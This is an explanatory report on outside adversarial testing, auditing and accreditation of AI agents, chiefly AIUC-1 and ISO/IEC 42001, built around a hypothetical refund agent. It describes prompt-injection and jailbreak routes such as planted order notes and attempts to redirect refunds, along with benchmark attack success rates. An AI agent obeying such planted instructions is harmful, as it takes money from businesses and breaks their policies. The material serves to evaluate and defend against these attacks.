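# Third-party adversarial testing of AI systems: what accredited auditors examine and how it differs from continuous internal red-teaming

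## What adversarial tests, audits and accreditation are

In third-party adversarial testing, people outside the company that built or runs an AI system attack it to find out how it fails and how often. Some certificates require such attacks. Some laws require an outside body to examine how a developer tests its models, which can mean reading the results of the developer's own attacks. The practice of attacking systems to test them comes from computer security, where companies have long hired outsiders to break into their networks. Certification comes from the older trade of checking products and factories against written standards. People in AI now use vocabulary from both trades, and words like "test", "audit" and "accredited" have more than one meaning.

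Adversarial testing is the general term for trying to make a system fail or misbehave and recording how often it does. Red-teaming means nearly the same thing, with more emphasis on people or programs acting as a real attacker would.

### An attack on a refund agent

An online shop might connect a language model to its software and use it as a customer-service agent that chats with customers, looks up orders and issues refunds. The shop's policy might be that refunds go only to the card that paid and that any refund above $200 needs a human's approval. An attacker wants the agent to pay out money that it should withhold under this policy.

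Much adversarial testing takes no technical skill. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases for comparing models), consists of ten common service scenarios and 100 scripts modelled on the ways customers try to talk an agent into breaking its policy. In an exchange from *TACT-Bench* (2026), a similar test of retail agents, a customer asks for a gift code by email as a one-time workaround, and the agent declines because the account has no pre-approval for one. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read while working, such as an order note, so that the agent obeys the note instead of its user. Some researchers extend the term to hostile text that the customer types directly.

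A test that limits the attacker's routes can greatly understate how often attacks succeed. In customer service tests on *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a platform for red-teaming agents, direct attacks through the user's message alone succeeded 30.6% of the time. The rate rose to 62.5% when attackers could also tamper with the agent's environment, and adding tampering with its tools did not increase it further.

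Deciding what counts as a failure is hard because issuing refunds is the agent's job. The DTap paper points out that the same refund call can resolve a complaint properly or break the policy, and that the agent cannot tell which without checking the policy's specific thresholds. Financial fraud was also the only customer-service category in which the tested agents complied with undisguised malicious goals. So the tester needs the written policy before the attack starts, and a record of the agent's tool calls as well as its messages to the customer.

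TACT-Bench replayed every scored attack and sorted the failures into three classes: calling a tool that the task forbade, making an unauthorised change without such a call, and failing to give the customer the resolution that the policy allowed. With no defence in place, unauthorised actions, which cover the first two classes, occurred in 17.3% of adversarial episodes. Two defences cut that to 8.4% and 6.6%. If episodes in which the attack only prevented the legitimate resolution are also counted, the failure rates under those defences are about 31% and 30%. Which measure a shop would use depends on whether it is more worried about theft or angry customers.

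The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. It means little without the number of attempts behind it. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), the researchers hid an instruction in the output of one of the agent's tools and varied how early in the task the agent met it. They counted a success when the attacker's chosen target turned up in an action that the agent took. In 20 control runs with nothing planted, it never did. The results for two of the positions show the arithmetic:

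| Position of the hidden instruction | Attempts | Successes | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool call | 20 | 12 | 60% | 38.7% to 78.1% |
| Fourth tool call | 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 16.1% |

The model was GPT-4o-mini, which is small and now old, so the success rates are weak evidence about current agents. The intervals are more useful because they show which true success rates are reasonably consistent with the result. Zero successes in 20 attempts is still consistent with a true rate of 16%. For n attempts without a success, the upper end of this kind of interval (a Wilson interval) is z²/(n + z²), with z = 1.96. A tester would therefore need about 380 attempts without a success to bring the upper end down to 1%.

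Even a 1% attack success rate may be too high if the attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of getting through at least once. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from refusals, and shops can block accounts.

### Attacking, checking and deciding

Measuring an attack success rate, checking that the measurement is sound, and deciding whether the rate is acceptable are three separate jobs. People often treat them as one, which causes a lot of confusion about AI audits.

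ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the glossary that two international standards bodies publish for this field, distinguishes testing from auditing. Testing determines a characteristic of something according to a procedure. An audit gathers relevant information and evaluates it objectively against requirements, which somebody must define before the audit begins. The results are then reviewed, and a decision is made on whether the evidence demonstrates that the requirements are fulfilled. If it does, a statement to that effect can follow. This statement, which is not a legal guarantee, is called a certification when an independent outside body issues it and a declaration when the company issues it about itself.

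The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the startup behind the AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents, applies this division to a nearly identical refund case. Its *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, describes a hypothetical agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or picks the wrong payment tool. The evidence that controls exist consists of configurations that limit which tools the agent may use, transaction caps, and logs of its tool calls. A separate test then involves attempting unauthorised actions, access to restricted data, and decisions outside the agent's intended scope. The report records the acceptance criteria, findings, repairs, retests and remaining risk. AIUC adds that the financial institution, not the assessor, decides whether that risk is acceptable.

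An auditor can confirm that a company red-teams its refund agent every quarter by reading the plans, results and repair tickets, without sending the agent any hostile messages. Audits against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI, examine the organisation, while AIUC-1 also requires attacks on the agent itself. Testing can also happen without an audit. Evaluators often attack a model, or measure what it can do, and publish their findings without setting a pass mark.

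### First, second and third parties

The same vocabulary classifies assessments by who performs them. In a first-party assessment, the provider assesses its own product. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the product. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no such interest. If a software vendor sells the refund agent to the shop, the vendor's own red team is a first party, the shop is a second party when it attacks the agent before signing the contract, and an independent laboratory is a third party.

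Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an outside consultant who works on the vendor's behalf and under its control still performs a first-party activity, so a vendor that hires a security firm has not necessarily obtained a third-party test. The definitions also count regulators that protect consumers as second parties, because they represent users' interests. In everyday discussion of AI, people tend to call anyone the vendor does not employ a third party.

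In this vocabulary, independence means freedom from another organisation's control, while impartiality means freedom from bias or conflicts of interest. An assessor can be independent without being impartial. For example, a laboratory that no other organisation controls still has a conflict of interest if it hopes the vendor will hire it again next year.

### The chain from accreditation to certificate

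A shop that buys the refund agent usually cannot test it thoroughly, so it asks for a certificate. Accreditation is meant to give the shop a reason to trust the certifier. Gaia-X's *Accreditation* reproduces the ISO/IEC definition of accreditation as a formal demonstration that an assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent in carrying out specific activities.

Suppose BSI, a large British certifier, has audited the vendor and issued it an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Three national accreditation bodies have accredited BSI to certify against that standard: ANAB in the United States, UKAS in the United Kingdom and RvA in the Netherlands. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another under another standard, ISO/IEC 17011, so that certificates from one country count in another. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations*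 (2026) describes how a single new organisation took over this system of mutual recognition from two older ones on 1 January 2026.

Trust passes down this chain from the peers to the accreditation body, the certifier, the vendor and the shop. Each check has a limited scope. The accreditation body examines how the certifier works but does not examine the refund agent. *The Value of Accreditation* (2025), from the American accreditation body A2LA, adds that accreditation attests competence within a defined scope. Skill at attacking agents would fall under a different scope from competence to audit a company's management of AI.

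"Accredited" also means different things in different schemes. An accreditation body can draw its authority from government, contracts, market acceptance or the owner of a certification scheme. The American audit firm Sensiba has two kinds of accreditation. ANAB accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001 in May 2025, and it holds provisional accreditation for AIUC-1 pending completion of a witness audit, in which an observer watches the auditor at work. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC itself accredits the auditors for its framework. Schellman, another AIUC-1 auditor, calls itself "authorized" for that framework and reserves "accredited" for its ANAB status, which is clearer. In the European Union, member states can also designate organisations, called notified bodies, to carry out assessments under EU law.

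Many well-known AI evaluators hold no accreditation, including METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators have no common standards for how they work with the companies they assess or for what their reports must include. Several have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions with questions about the circumstances of an evaluation and about conflicts of interest. Answering these questions discloses information that readers can use to judge an evaluator, but it does not mean that a higher body has judged the evaluator competent. A lack of accreditation does not show that an evaluator is worse at the work, but it does mean that readers have to judge the evaluator by its methods and record.

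### What outside assessors do for AI developers

The Frontier Model Forum, the association of companies that build the most capable AI models, gives the fullest description of the purpose of outside assessments at those companies. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) lists three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. The assessor may rerun the developer's tests, review whether the tests measure what they are meant to, or check the whole argument from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe to release. For the refund agent, an assessor might repeat the vendor's 20 attacks and then object that 20 is too few. Rerunning tests requires a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, which the Forum admits are often hard to get. Reviewing documents is easier, but they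 show the intended design, so the reviewer can miss faults that appear only when the system runs.

Robustness assessments test the developer's safety claims using different methods from the developer's. They include adversarial testing by outsiders and open-ended evaluations in which the assessor picks the method. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving adversarial testers a model with representative safeguards in place, a list of known weaknesses so that they do not waste time rediscovering them, and a clear statement of what the model may and may not produce. It also acknowledges that the outcome depends heavily on the testers' skill, and that the most dangerous attacks may be found only after release, when many more people are trying.

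Supplementation means providing the developer with expertise or staff that it lacks. A biosecurity specialist might design a test for the developer's internal use, or extra testers might join during a busy period before a release. This work is mainly meant to help the developer do its own assessment, rather than to judge a safety claim. If the developer controls the work, it would be first-party under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, although the Forum counts it as third-party assessment. The statement "third parties tested the model" can therefore refer to an independent attack or to a few weeks of specialist help.

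The Forum deliberately excludes regulatory compliance and broader AI auditing from its list, so the list does not cover certification. Its report describes practices that member firms use or have considered, but does not set rules for them.

### Outside tests and continuous internal red-teaming

A typical outside test is a point-in-time test, which covers one version of a system, in one configuration, during a fixed and sometimes very short period. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' abilities in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, while AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more. In continuous internal red-teaming, the company attacks its own systems all the time, usually with largely automated tools, and can test again after each change. Internal testers also tend to have much wider access, since they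 know how the system was developed and can look inside it, whereas the Forum advises giving outsiders only the minimum information their task requires. Outside testers are more independent because they don't answer to the company whose product they are attacking, although METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with developers. Only the company can fix the problems that either kind of tester finds. An internal team can pass a successful attack on the refund agent straight to the engineers and try it again on the repaired version, while an outside tester reports the finding and may have left before anyone acts on it.

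## AIUC-1: a certificate for AI agents that requires outside attack tests

To get an AIUC-1 certificate for its AI agent, a vendor must let outsiders attack the agent, and it must let them do so again every three months to keep the certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched the scheme in 2025. In July 2026, AIUC told the Financial Stability Board (FSB) that it accredits outside auditors to assess the vendor's controls, meaning its safeguards and procedures. AIUC itself runs the technical tests, reviews the assessment materials and issues the certificate.

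### What the July 2026 release requires

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The 15 July 2026 release has 51 requirements in force, covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Six of them concern tests by outsiders.

B001, titled "Third-party testing of adversarial robustness", requires a testing programme to "validate system resilience against adversarial inputs and prompt injection attempts". The attacks should follow a written list of threats, and AIUC suggests drawing on the list from NIST, the American standards agency. AIUC's examples of suitable tests include structured red-teaming, jailbreaks, prompt injection and simulated malicious tool calls. The vendor should give each finding an owner and a deadline for the fix.

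The other five requirements are more explicit about hiring outsiders. Under C010, the vendor must appoint "expert third parties to evaluate system robustness to harmful outputs", which include angry responses, high-risk advice, bias and deception. C011 requires the same for outputs outside the agent's job, such as medical advice from a refund agent, and C012 for other high-risk outputs on the vendor's own list of risks. Under D002, the outsiders "evaluate hallucinated outputs", meaning statements the agent has made up. D004 covers tool calls and names three kinds of failure: "executing unauthorized actions, accessing restricted information, or making decisions beyond their intended scope". All five require testing at least every three months. The main text of B001 mentions neither outsiders nor an interval. "Third-party" appears only in its title and "quarterly" only in the more detailed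 guidance, although AIUC counts B001 among the external evaluations in its submission.

For each requirement, AIUC lists controls that the vendor "should" or "may" put in place. In *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a page from the certified voice-AI company ElevenLabs, Limebear counts 130 controls, half of them mandatory and half optional depending on what the agent does. Some whole requirements are also optional, including C008, on monitoring the agent's outputs across risk categories, and C007, on flagging high-risk outputs for human review. A vendor can therefore hold the certificate without an audit of its day-to-day monitoring for these risks.

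AIUC-1 also requires internal testing. Under C002, the vendor must test the agent before deploying any change that needs formal approval, and an accountable person should sign off the results. E004 requires the vendor to define those changes. AIUC's examples are a different model, a material edit to the agent's main instructions, guardrails added or removed, changes to the user's workflow, and a 10% swing in performance on evaluations. The outside tests, by contrast, run on a schedule. The auditor can check the records of the internal tests, but nobody outside the company has to repeat them.

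The standard is weakest on the gravest kinds of misuse, namely help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The only evidence that AIUC lists as a "should" for these two requirements is test results from the developer of the underlying model, so a vendor could meet both with another company's paperwork. Zeltser advises buyers to look for the specific testing behind the safety and society requirements, because documentation alone can satisfy some of them.

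### From scoping to certificate

A certificate applies to one product, so the process starts with scoping. Sensiba, one of the auditors, describes a kickoff in which the parties define the agent, identify the people involved and review the architecture. For the refund agent, a useful scope would list the model version, the agent's instructions, the order look-up and refund tools, the data it can read, its permissions, and the point at which a human must approve a payment. AIUC told the FSB that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether an agent built on it is properly controlled.

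The next step is a gap assessment, which compares the vendor's policies and safeguards with the requirements. The vendor then fixes whatever is missing. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes security practices for cloud computing and AI, describes vendors doing this with AIUC's own team. Sensiba's auditors also help clients identify gaps. In *The Trust Gap in AI*, an episode of the podcast Security & GRC Decoded, AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani said that outside service firms now do some of this preparation. He said that getting ready often takes six months and the formal process then takes about eight weeks. Certified companies advertise shorter periods. Limebear gives four to eight weeks for all the stages, including the gap assessment, and Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from the maker of a certified customer-service agent, gives roughly four to ten.

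The vendor must then give the auditor its written policies, the configuration and code that implement them, and logs that show whether the safeguards operated. For tests, AIUC's advice to the FSB calls for a record of the methods, conditions, data, acceptance criteria and results. Each finding needs a severity rating, a fix and a retest. If the vendor temporarily accepts a weakness, the record should include that exception and its expiry date.

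AIUC advises against treating an agent's written reasoning as authoritative evidence, because the reasoning a model displays may not match the steps it took. It prefers what it calls execution records: the inputs and outputs, the content the agent retrieved, each tool call with its parameters and result, the permissions the agent used, any human approvals, and the consequences. For example, if an agent explained that it checked the refund policy before paying, the log would show whether it opened the policy.

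AIUC's technical tests take up the first half of the eight weeks. David Meyer, who works on certification at AIUC, told Security & GRC Decoded that the testers first work out what the agent does and which data it can reach. They write scenarios the agent might meet in production, each combining a risk, such as leaking data, with a type of attack. They then decide how many prompts of each type to send, run them and grade the answers. Meyer calls this black-box testing because the testers ignore how the agent works inside. It is combined with white-box testing, in which someone reads the code to see which guardrails the vendor has configured. Each method can catch problems that the other misses. An agent with no guardrails might behave well on the prompts the testers chose, and a guardrail that looks sensible in the code might fail under attack.

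The auditors join in the second half to verify the policies and the safeguards in the code. BSI describes its part, the "Operational Controls Audit", as an assessment of the organisation's governance, policies, processes and controls. Sensiba stresses that an accredited auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, but it puts this review before the adversarial prompts.

Limebear writes that the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate, but AIUC says it issues the certificate itself after reviewing the materials, and Fin says only AIUC can issue one. The vendor also gets an audit report that includes the test results and that Meyer puts at about a hundred pages. The vendor can list the certificate in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance. According to Fin, the vendor mitigates the vulnerabilities that the tests expose before the final report, so a buyer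 should ask for the results from both before and after these changes.

The certificate is valid for 12 months, and the vendor needs a full audit of the controls to renew it. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter and adds the newest results to the report. Fin describes the quarterly tests as a condition of keeping the certificate, but still calls it a point-in-time assessment. That seems right, because AIUC tests the agent's behaviour only once a quarter and the vendor's procedures get a full audit only once a year. If the shop's staff stopped checking the approval queue a month after the audit, a quarterly attack test might not reveal it. AIUC does not explain in its submission what happens to a certificate when a retest goes badly.

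### The refund agent under D003 and D004

AIUC used an unauthorised refund as its worked example for the FSB, so its controls closely fit the shop's agent. Control D003 requires safeguards on the agent's tools, and control D004 requires outside testers to attack them.

| Control | Evidence for the refund agent | Who assesses or tests it |
|---|---|---|
| D003.1, tool authorisation and validation | Settings or code that let the agent call only approved tools and reject a refund to any other card | Auditor |
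| D003.2, rate or transaction limits | A cap on the size of each refund, and on how many the agent can issue in a day | Auditor |
| D003.3, tool-call records | Logs of every refund call, with the amount, the card and whether the payment went through | Auditor |
| D003.4, human approval for sensitive actions | Records of who approved each refund above $200 | Auditor, if the vendor selected this control |
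| D004.1, outside test of tool calls | Results of attempts to get money sent to another card, to see a stranger's order or to skip the approval | AIUC |

Human approval is a supplemental control, so an agent could pass the audit of D003 without anyone checking the approval step the shop relies on. A hard cap of $200 under D003.2 would instead protect the shop by stopping the agent from making larger refunds at all. The shop would have to read the report to find out which of these controls the auditor saw.

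Suppose AIUC's testers make 200 attempts to redirect a refund, and the agent sends the money to the wrong card in three of them, an attack success rate of 1.5%. Testers can see from the logs that the refund tool checked the amount but never compared the card with the one on the order. The vendor adds that check to the tool itself, so a refund to a different card fails even if the agent has been tricked into requesting it, and the testers repeat the 200 attempts. The report should then include both sets of results and describe the fix, so the shop can decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

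How to score the second round is less obvious. If the agent still requests the wrong refund three times and the tool blocks it each time, no money is lost, but attackers can still manipulate the agent. D004 refers to tool calls "executing" unauthorised actions, which suggests that a blocked request would pass. A tester who wanted to know how the agent would behave with a payment system that had weaker checks would count the blocked request as a failure. D004 also doesn't list failing to give a customer a refund they are owed. Counting such cases raised the failure rates in TACT-Bench several times over.

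The test conditions matter as much as the scoring, because attackers do better when they can tamper with the agent's environment, as they did in the DTap tests. If AIUC's testers posed only as customers and never planted anything in an order note, the shop would learn little about prompt injection from a low attack success rate. AIUC asks for test conditions in the evidence, and a buyer can compare them with the routes open to a real attacker.

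The shop also has to check whose agent AIUC tested, because a certificate for the vendor's standard product doesn't establish that the shop set its own limits correctly. In wording it proposed to the FSB, AIUC likewise states that a provider's certificates can inform a customer's checks but do not demonstrate that a particular use is properly configured. A customer can get a certificate for its own version. Limebear writes that companies building on ElevenLabs' platform start with up to 75% of the requirements already met, and that Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, certified its voice agent in four weeks with less than two hours of engineering time to configure the tests. Building on the platform reduces the work of certification, but it also means that most of the evidence may concern the platform, while mistakes in permissions and limits tend to arise in the part the customer sets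 up.

### Pass marks and test counts

AIUC's July release contains no numerical pass mark for any attack test. Limebear writes that AIUC-1 produces pass and fail rates for each category of risk and that companies receive the certificate "upon passing", so someone must decide which rates are good enough. AIUC may set these limits for each agent, or keep them in documents that only clients see. Without seeing the limits, an outsider can't tell whether two certified agents met the same standard.

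At present, a buyer has to look for the acceptance criteria in the audit report. AIUC could instead publish a separate limit for each kind of harm, or require each vendor to publish the limits it agreed to. A single limit may not suit every harm, because most shops can tolerate a 1% chance of a rude reply but might not accept a 1% chance of sending money to a thief.

Companies advertise the number of tests instead. Dattani speaks only of "thousands" of simulations. The claim of 5,000 adversarial simulations sometimes made about AIUC-1 probably rounds down ElevenLabs' figure of 5,835 technical tests across 14 risk categories. The claim of 2,000 scenarios seems to come from UiPath, a maker of workflow automation software. *AIUC-1*, a secondary source on ai-era.pages.dev, reports more than 2,000 enterprise risk scenarios for UiPath. PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* reports more than 3,000 evaluations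 for the legal AI company Harvey, and "thousands" across a dozen risk categories for the coding tool Cursor.

These companies count different things, or at least use different words for them. Meyer describes a scenario as a risk combined with a type of attack, for which testers may send many prompts. UiPath's 2,000 scenarios could therefore involve more prompts than ElevenLabs' 5,835 tests. A "test" might be one message or a long conversation. Dattani says a single test can run to hundreds or thousands of lines of code, or be text in a foreign language or a voice call.

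All of these figures also omit how many attacks succeeded. ElevenLabs' total averages about 417 tests per category. If the testers used ten types of attack in each category, each combination of category and attack type would get about 42 attempts. Even if none of those attempts succeeded, the true success rate could still be 8%.

Meyer says that AIUC runs enough prompts to reach "statistical significance". More prompts make an estimate more precise, but only for the mixture of prompts that the testers chose, which AIUC tries to match to what the agent will face in production. That suits an insurer, who wants to know how often an agent will fail across all its customers and what the failures will cost. Dattani says that AIUC uses the simulations to estimate a distribution of losses. The approach is less suited to a security team, because an attacker who finds one prompt that works will send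 it repeatedly, and a low average failure rate across thousands of prompts can hide it. The shop would learn more from the worst result for each type of attack than from the overall rate.

### Changes that should trigger a new assessment

In its submission to the FSB, AIUC defines a material change as one that could reasonably alter the risk of an AI use, the effectiveness of a control, the system's approved operating limits, or the conclusion of an earlier assessment. It lists ten kinds of material change and says the list is not exhaustive.

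| What changes | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| The model, its provider, fine-tuning or safety settings | The vendor switches to a newer and cheaper model |
| Instructions, policies, routing, retrieval sources or guardrails | The shop rewrites the refund policy that the agent reads |
| Data sources, rights, sensitivity or distribution | The agent gains access to payment histories |
| Tools, connected systems or external communications | The agent can now issue gift cards |
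| Identities, permissions, transaction authority or approval thresholds | The approval threshold rises from $200 to $500 |
| Memory, autonomy, delegation or interaction with other agents | The agent starts to remember customers between chats |
| Monitoring, logging, recovery or human oversight | Staff stop reviewing the refund log every day |
| Hosting, environment, supply chain or critical suppliers | The vendor moves to another cloud provider |
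| Scale, geography, customers, business line or intended use | The shop opens in another country |
| Threats, incidents, performance or newly identified capabilities | Fraudsters find an attack that works on similar agents |

AIUC recommends that the company work out which risks, controls and tests a change affects and reassess only those, provided it can show that the rest are unaffected. If the approval threshold goes up to $500, the shop would need new tests of refunds between $200 and $500 but could probably keep its results on offensive language. The effects of replacing the model are harder to isolate, because the model affects everything the agent does. If a change takes the agent beyond its approved limits, AIUC says the company should revisit the decision to deploy it before expanding its use.

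This list is AIUC's advice to the FSB about how financial institutions should manage AI. The July release of AIUC-1 does not require outside testers to return after each of these changes. It has a shorter list of examples in E004, which trigger formal approval and internal tests, and it requires quarterly retests, which Meyer says are meant to catch changes in the product or the underlying model. A vendor could replace its model the day after a retest and serve customers for almost three months before outsiders attacked the new version. During that time, the evidence for the new version would come from the vendor's own testers. The last row of the table is a problem for internal tests too, because a new attack can make an old result obsolete without any change by the vendor that would trigger its approval process.

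### How AIUC accredits its auditors

At first, AIUC wrote the standard, helped companies prepare, tested their agents, and handled the audits and certification itself. Dattani told Security & GRC Decoded that this was deliberate, because applying the standard was a quick way to find out where it was unclear or left risks out. AIUC has since handed audits to other firms, starting with Schellman. Dattani said that Coalfire, a cybersecurity firm, had received provisional accreditation and that more auditors were on the way.

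AIUC trains auditors and checks their work to make sure they interpret the standard correctly and consistently. A new firm can start with provisional accreditation and becomes fully accredited after a witness audit, in which it is observed at work. Observation is a sensible way to judge a firm, since an auditor can know the requirements well and still accept a screenshot when it should have asked for the log.

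AIUC's accreditation is separate from the ANAB accreditation that Schellman and BSI hold for ISO/IEC 42001. The ANAB accreditation doesn't cover audits of agents against AIUC-1. The two are easy to confuse. For example, ai-era.pages.dev calls Schellman the first "ANAB-accredited AIUC-1 auditor". No outside body backs AIUC's accreditation, and Zeltser notes that calling AIUC-1 a "standard" rests on AIUC's own authority.

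The outside auditors also don't repeat the attacks. AIUC has kept the technical testing in-house because, according to Dattani, it is very hard to know whether someone else ran the tests rigorously, covered all the risks and graded the answers accurately. Customers have the same difficulty judging AIUC's tests.

### The dispute over AIUC's conflicts of interest

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, criticizes AIUC-1 for not defining "AI agent", which lets the vendor decide what counts as one and which agent to submit, including its tools, data flows and setting. AIUC has proposed a definition to the FSB, but even an agreed definition would not stop a vendor from certifying its safest product and displaying the badge next to all its products. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

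The vendor also picks its auditor. Zeltser worries that audit firms competing for repeat business will promise fast, easy audits, as some have with SOC 2, a common report on a company's security controls. Any auditor paid by its client faces this problem. AIUC's checks on its auditors should help, and Dattani said that AIUC must avoid "another SOC two". Auditors have a reason to be careful because AIUC can drop them, but that also gives them much less reason to question AIUC's own test results.

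Zeltser thinks the most serious problem is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that the certificate makes available. He cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. If AIUC fails an agent, it risks losing a certification customer and a possible insurance customer. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were inflated.

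AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict. Zeltser reports their argument that losses on certified agents would fall directly on AIUC. Dattani made a slightly different argument on the podcast, based on AIUC's revenue. AIUC charges a fee for certification, and insurers pay it for AIUC-1 data when a certified company buys cover. Because AIUC's revenue depends on how well it prices the policies, he argued, it has "every incentive in the world to hold the bar high". On another podcast, GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1*, he also described the insurance as AIUC's own financial stake.

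The argument has some force. A credit rating agency didn't have to pay when a bond it had rated highly defaulted, and a company with money at stake in an agent's failures would have a better reason to look for them. It is less clear how much AIUC has at stake. *AIUC-1 Explained*, published by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, reports that AIUC earns a commission and a contingent commission on business that a partner insurer carries. If this is right, the insurer would pay the claims, and heavy losses would affect AIUC only indirectly, by reducing its contingent commission, which usually depends on how profitable the policies are.

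Timing weakens the incentive further. AIUC receives the certification fee whether or not the customer buys insurance, while claims arrive later and only from insured companies. Some harms may never become claims, such as when a customer gives up on a refund they were owed. An insurer can also profit from covering an agent that fails often if the premium is high enough, so the insurance gives AIUC a good reason to measure failures accurately but a weaker reason to insist that they be rare. Figures on how much of AIUC's income comes from certification and how much from insurance, and on the share of applicants it turns down, would help to show how strong the incentive is.

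Dattani also described a consortium of about 250 people, many of them security leaders at large companies, who review changes to the standard and can hold AIUC to account. They represent buyers of AI agents, so they have an interest in a strict standard. Vendors contribute to the standard too. ElevenLabs, which holds the certificate, helps to shape the requirements for voice agents. It has useful expertise, but it also has to meet the requirements it helps to write.

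AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the FSB and urged institutions not to let certificates replace their own judgment. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". This applies to AIUC-1 too, because if AIUC's tests overlook a type of attack, every certified agent could have the same weakness. The accredited auditors would probably not notice, since they don't run the attacks.

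Dattani says AIUC is working on a way to let others run the tests without making them less rigorous, and he cites the early years of PCI, the security standard for payment cards, as a model. Outside testers would make it easier to check whether AIUC's methods miss anything, especially if they could choose their own attacks instead of rerunning AIUC's. AIUC would still write the standard, accredit the firms and issue the certificates. For now, Zeltser advises buyers to treat the report as useful evidence that someone tested the agent's controls, and to ask for the results of the latest quarterly retest.

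## ISO/IEC 42001 and HITRUST: certificates that check whether a company tests its own systems

For both ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI security certification from HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies companies' security, the auditor checks that a company attacked its own AI systems, or hired someone to do so, and acted on the results. The auditor does not have to send the systems any hostile messages.

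Testing an agent and auditing its vendor's testing process can lead to opposite conclusions. The test gives evidence about how the agent behaves now, while the audit gives evidence about whether the vendor is likely to find and fix faults. Suppose the vendor of the refund agent attacks it 200 times before a release, finds that six attacks succeed, and fixes the causes. An auditor who reads the records would see a process that works, but an outside tester who tried a different kind of attack might get money out of the agent in an afternoon. Conversely, an agent might withstand a week of outside attacks even though its vendor has no test plan and will release the next version unchecked.

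### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023 and sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles, processes and records through which an organisation manages its AI. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, the draft European edition, describes the standard as applicable to organisations of any type, size or sector that provide or use AI. The vendor of the refund agent would get a certificate for how it builds and runs its AI, within a scope the vendor defines.

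The company starts by assessing the risks of its AI systems and choosing controls to deal with them. It compares its choices with the 38 controls in the standard's Annex A and has to justify leaving any of them out. Several parts of the standard bear on testing and monitoring:

| Part of ISO/IEC 42001 | What the company must do | What an auditor might ask the refund agent's vendor for |
|---|---|---|
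| Clause 6.1, risks | Assess AI risks and choose controls | A risk register that includes unauthorised refunds and prompt injection |
| Clause 8.1, operation | Run the chosen controls and monitor whether they work | Release records for recent versions of the agent |
| Clause 9.1, monitoring and measurement | Decide what to measure and when, and evaluate the results | Attack success rates over the past year |
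| Clause 9.2, internal audit | Audit its own management system at planned intervals | The latest internal audit report |
| Clause 10.2, corrective action | Correct failures to meet requirements, deal with their causes and review whether the correction worked | Repair tickets and retests for attacks that succeeded |
| Control A.6.2.4, verification and validation | Document how it tests AI systems and by what criteria | The red-team plan, the vendor's own pass mark and the results |
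| Control A.6.2.6, operation and monitoring | Document how it monitors, repairs and updates a running system | Alerts for unusual refunds, and what staff did about them |
| Control A.6.2.8, event logs | Decide when to keep logs, at least while the system is in use | Logs of the agent's refund calls |

None of these parts prescribes a particular attack or a maximum attack success rate. If the vendor accepted a success rate of up to 5% and its red team measured 4%, the agent would meet the vendor's criterion. An auditor could ask how the vendor chose 5%, and might object if the risk assessment didn't justify it, but the standard contains no figure to compare it with.

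### The three-year audit cycle

The procedure for the initial audit comes from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. In stage 1, the auditor reads the company's documents, checks the scope and judges whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company does what its documents describe. For example, an auditor might pick three releases of the refund agent and ask for the test report behind each. Someone who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate.

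The certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the management system but always includes earlier failures, complaints and the company's internal audits. The certifier does a fuller audit before renewal. It can also carry out special audits between these visits, and can suspend, withdraw or narrow a certificate.

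A surveillance audit is a good opportunity to check whether the vendor keeps its promises. If the vendor said in the first year that it would retest the refund tool after a repair, the auditor can ask to see the retest in the second. The auditor would still learn about the agent's behaviour only from the vendor's records.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of the certifiers

A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets additional rules for these certifiers (ISO/IEC, 2025). The rules supplement ISO/IEC 17021-1 and include specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff because this is a new certification market, according to the British edition, *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (BSI, 2025).

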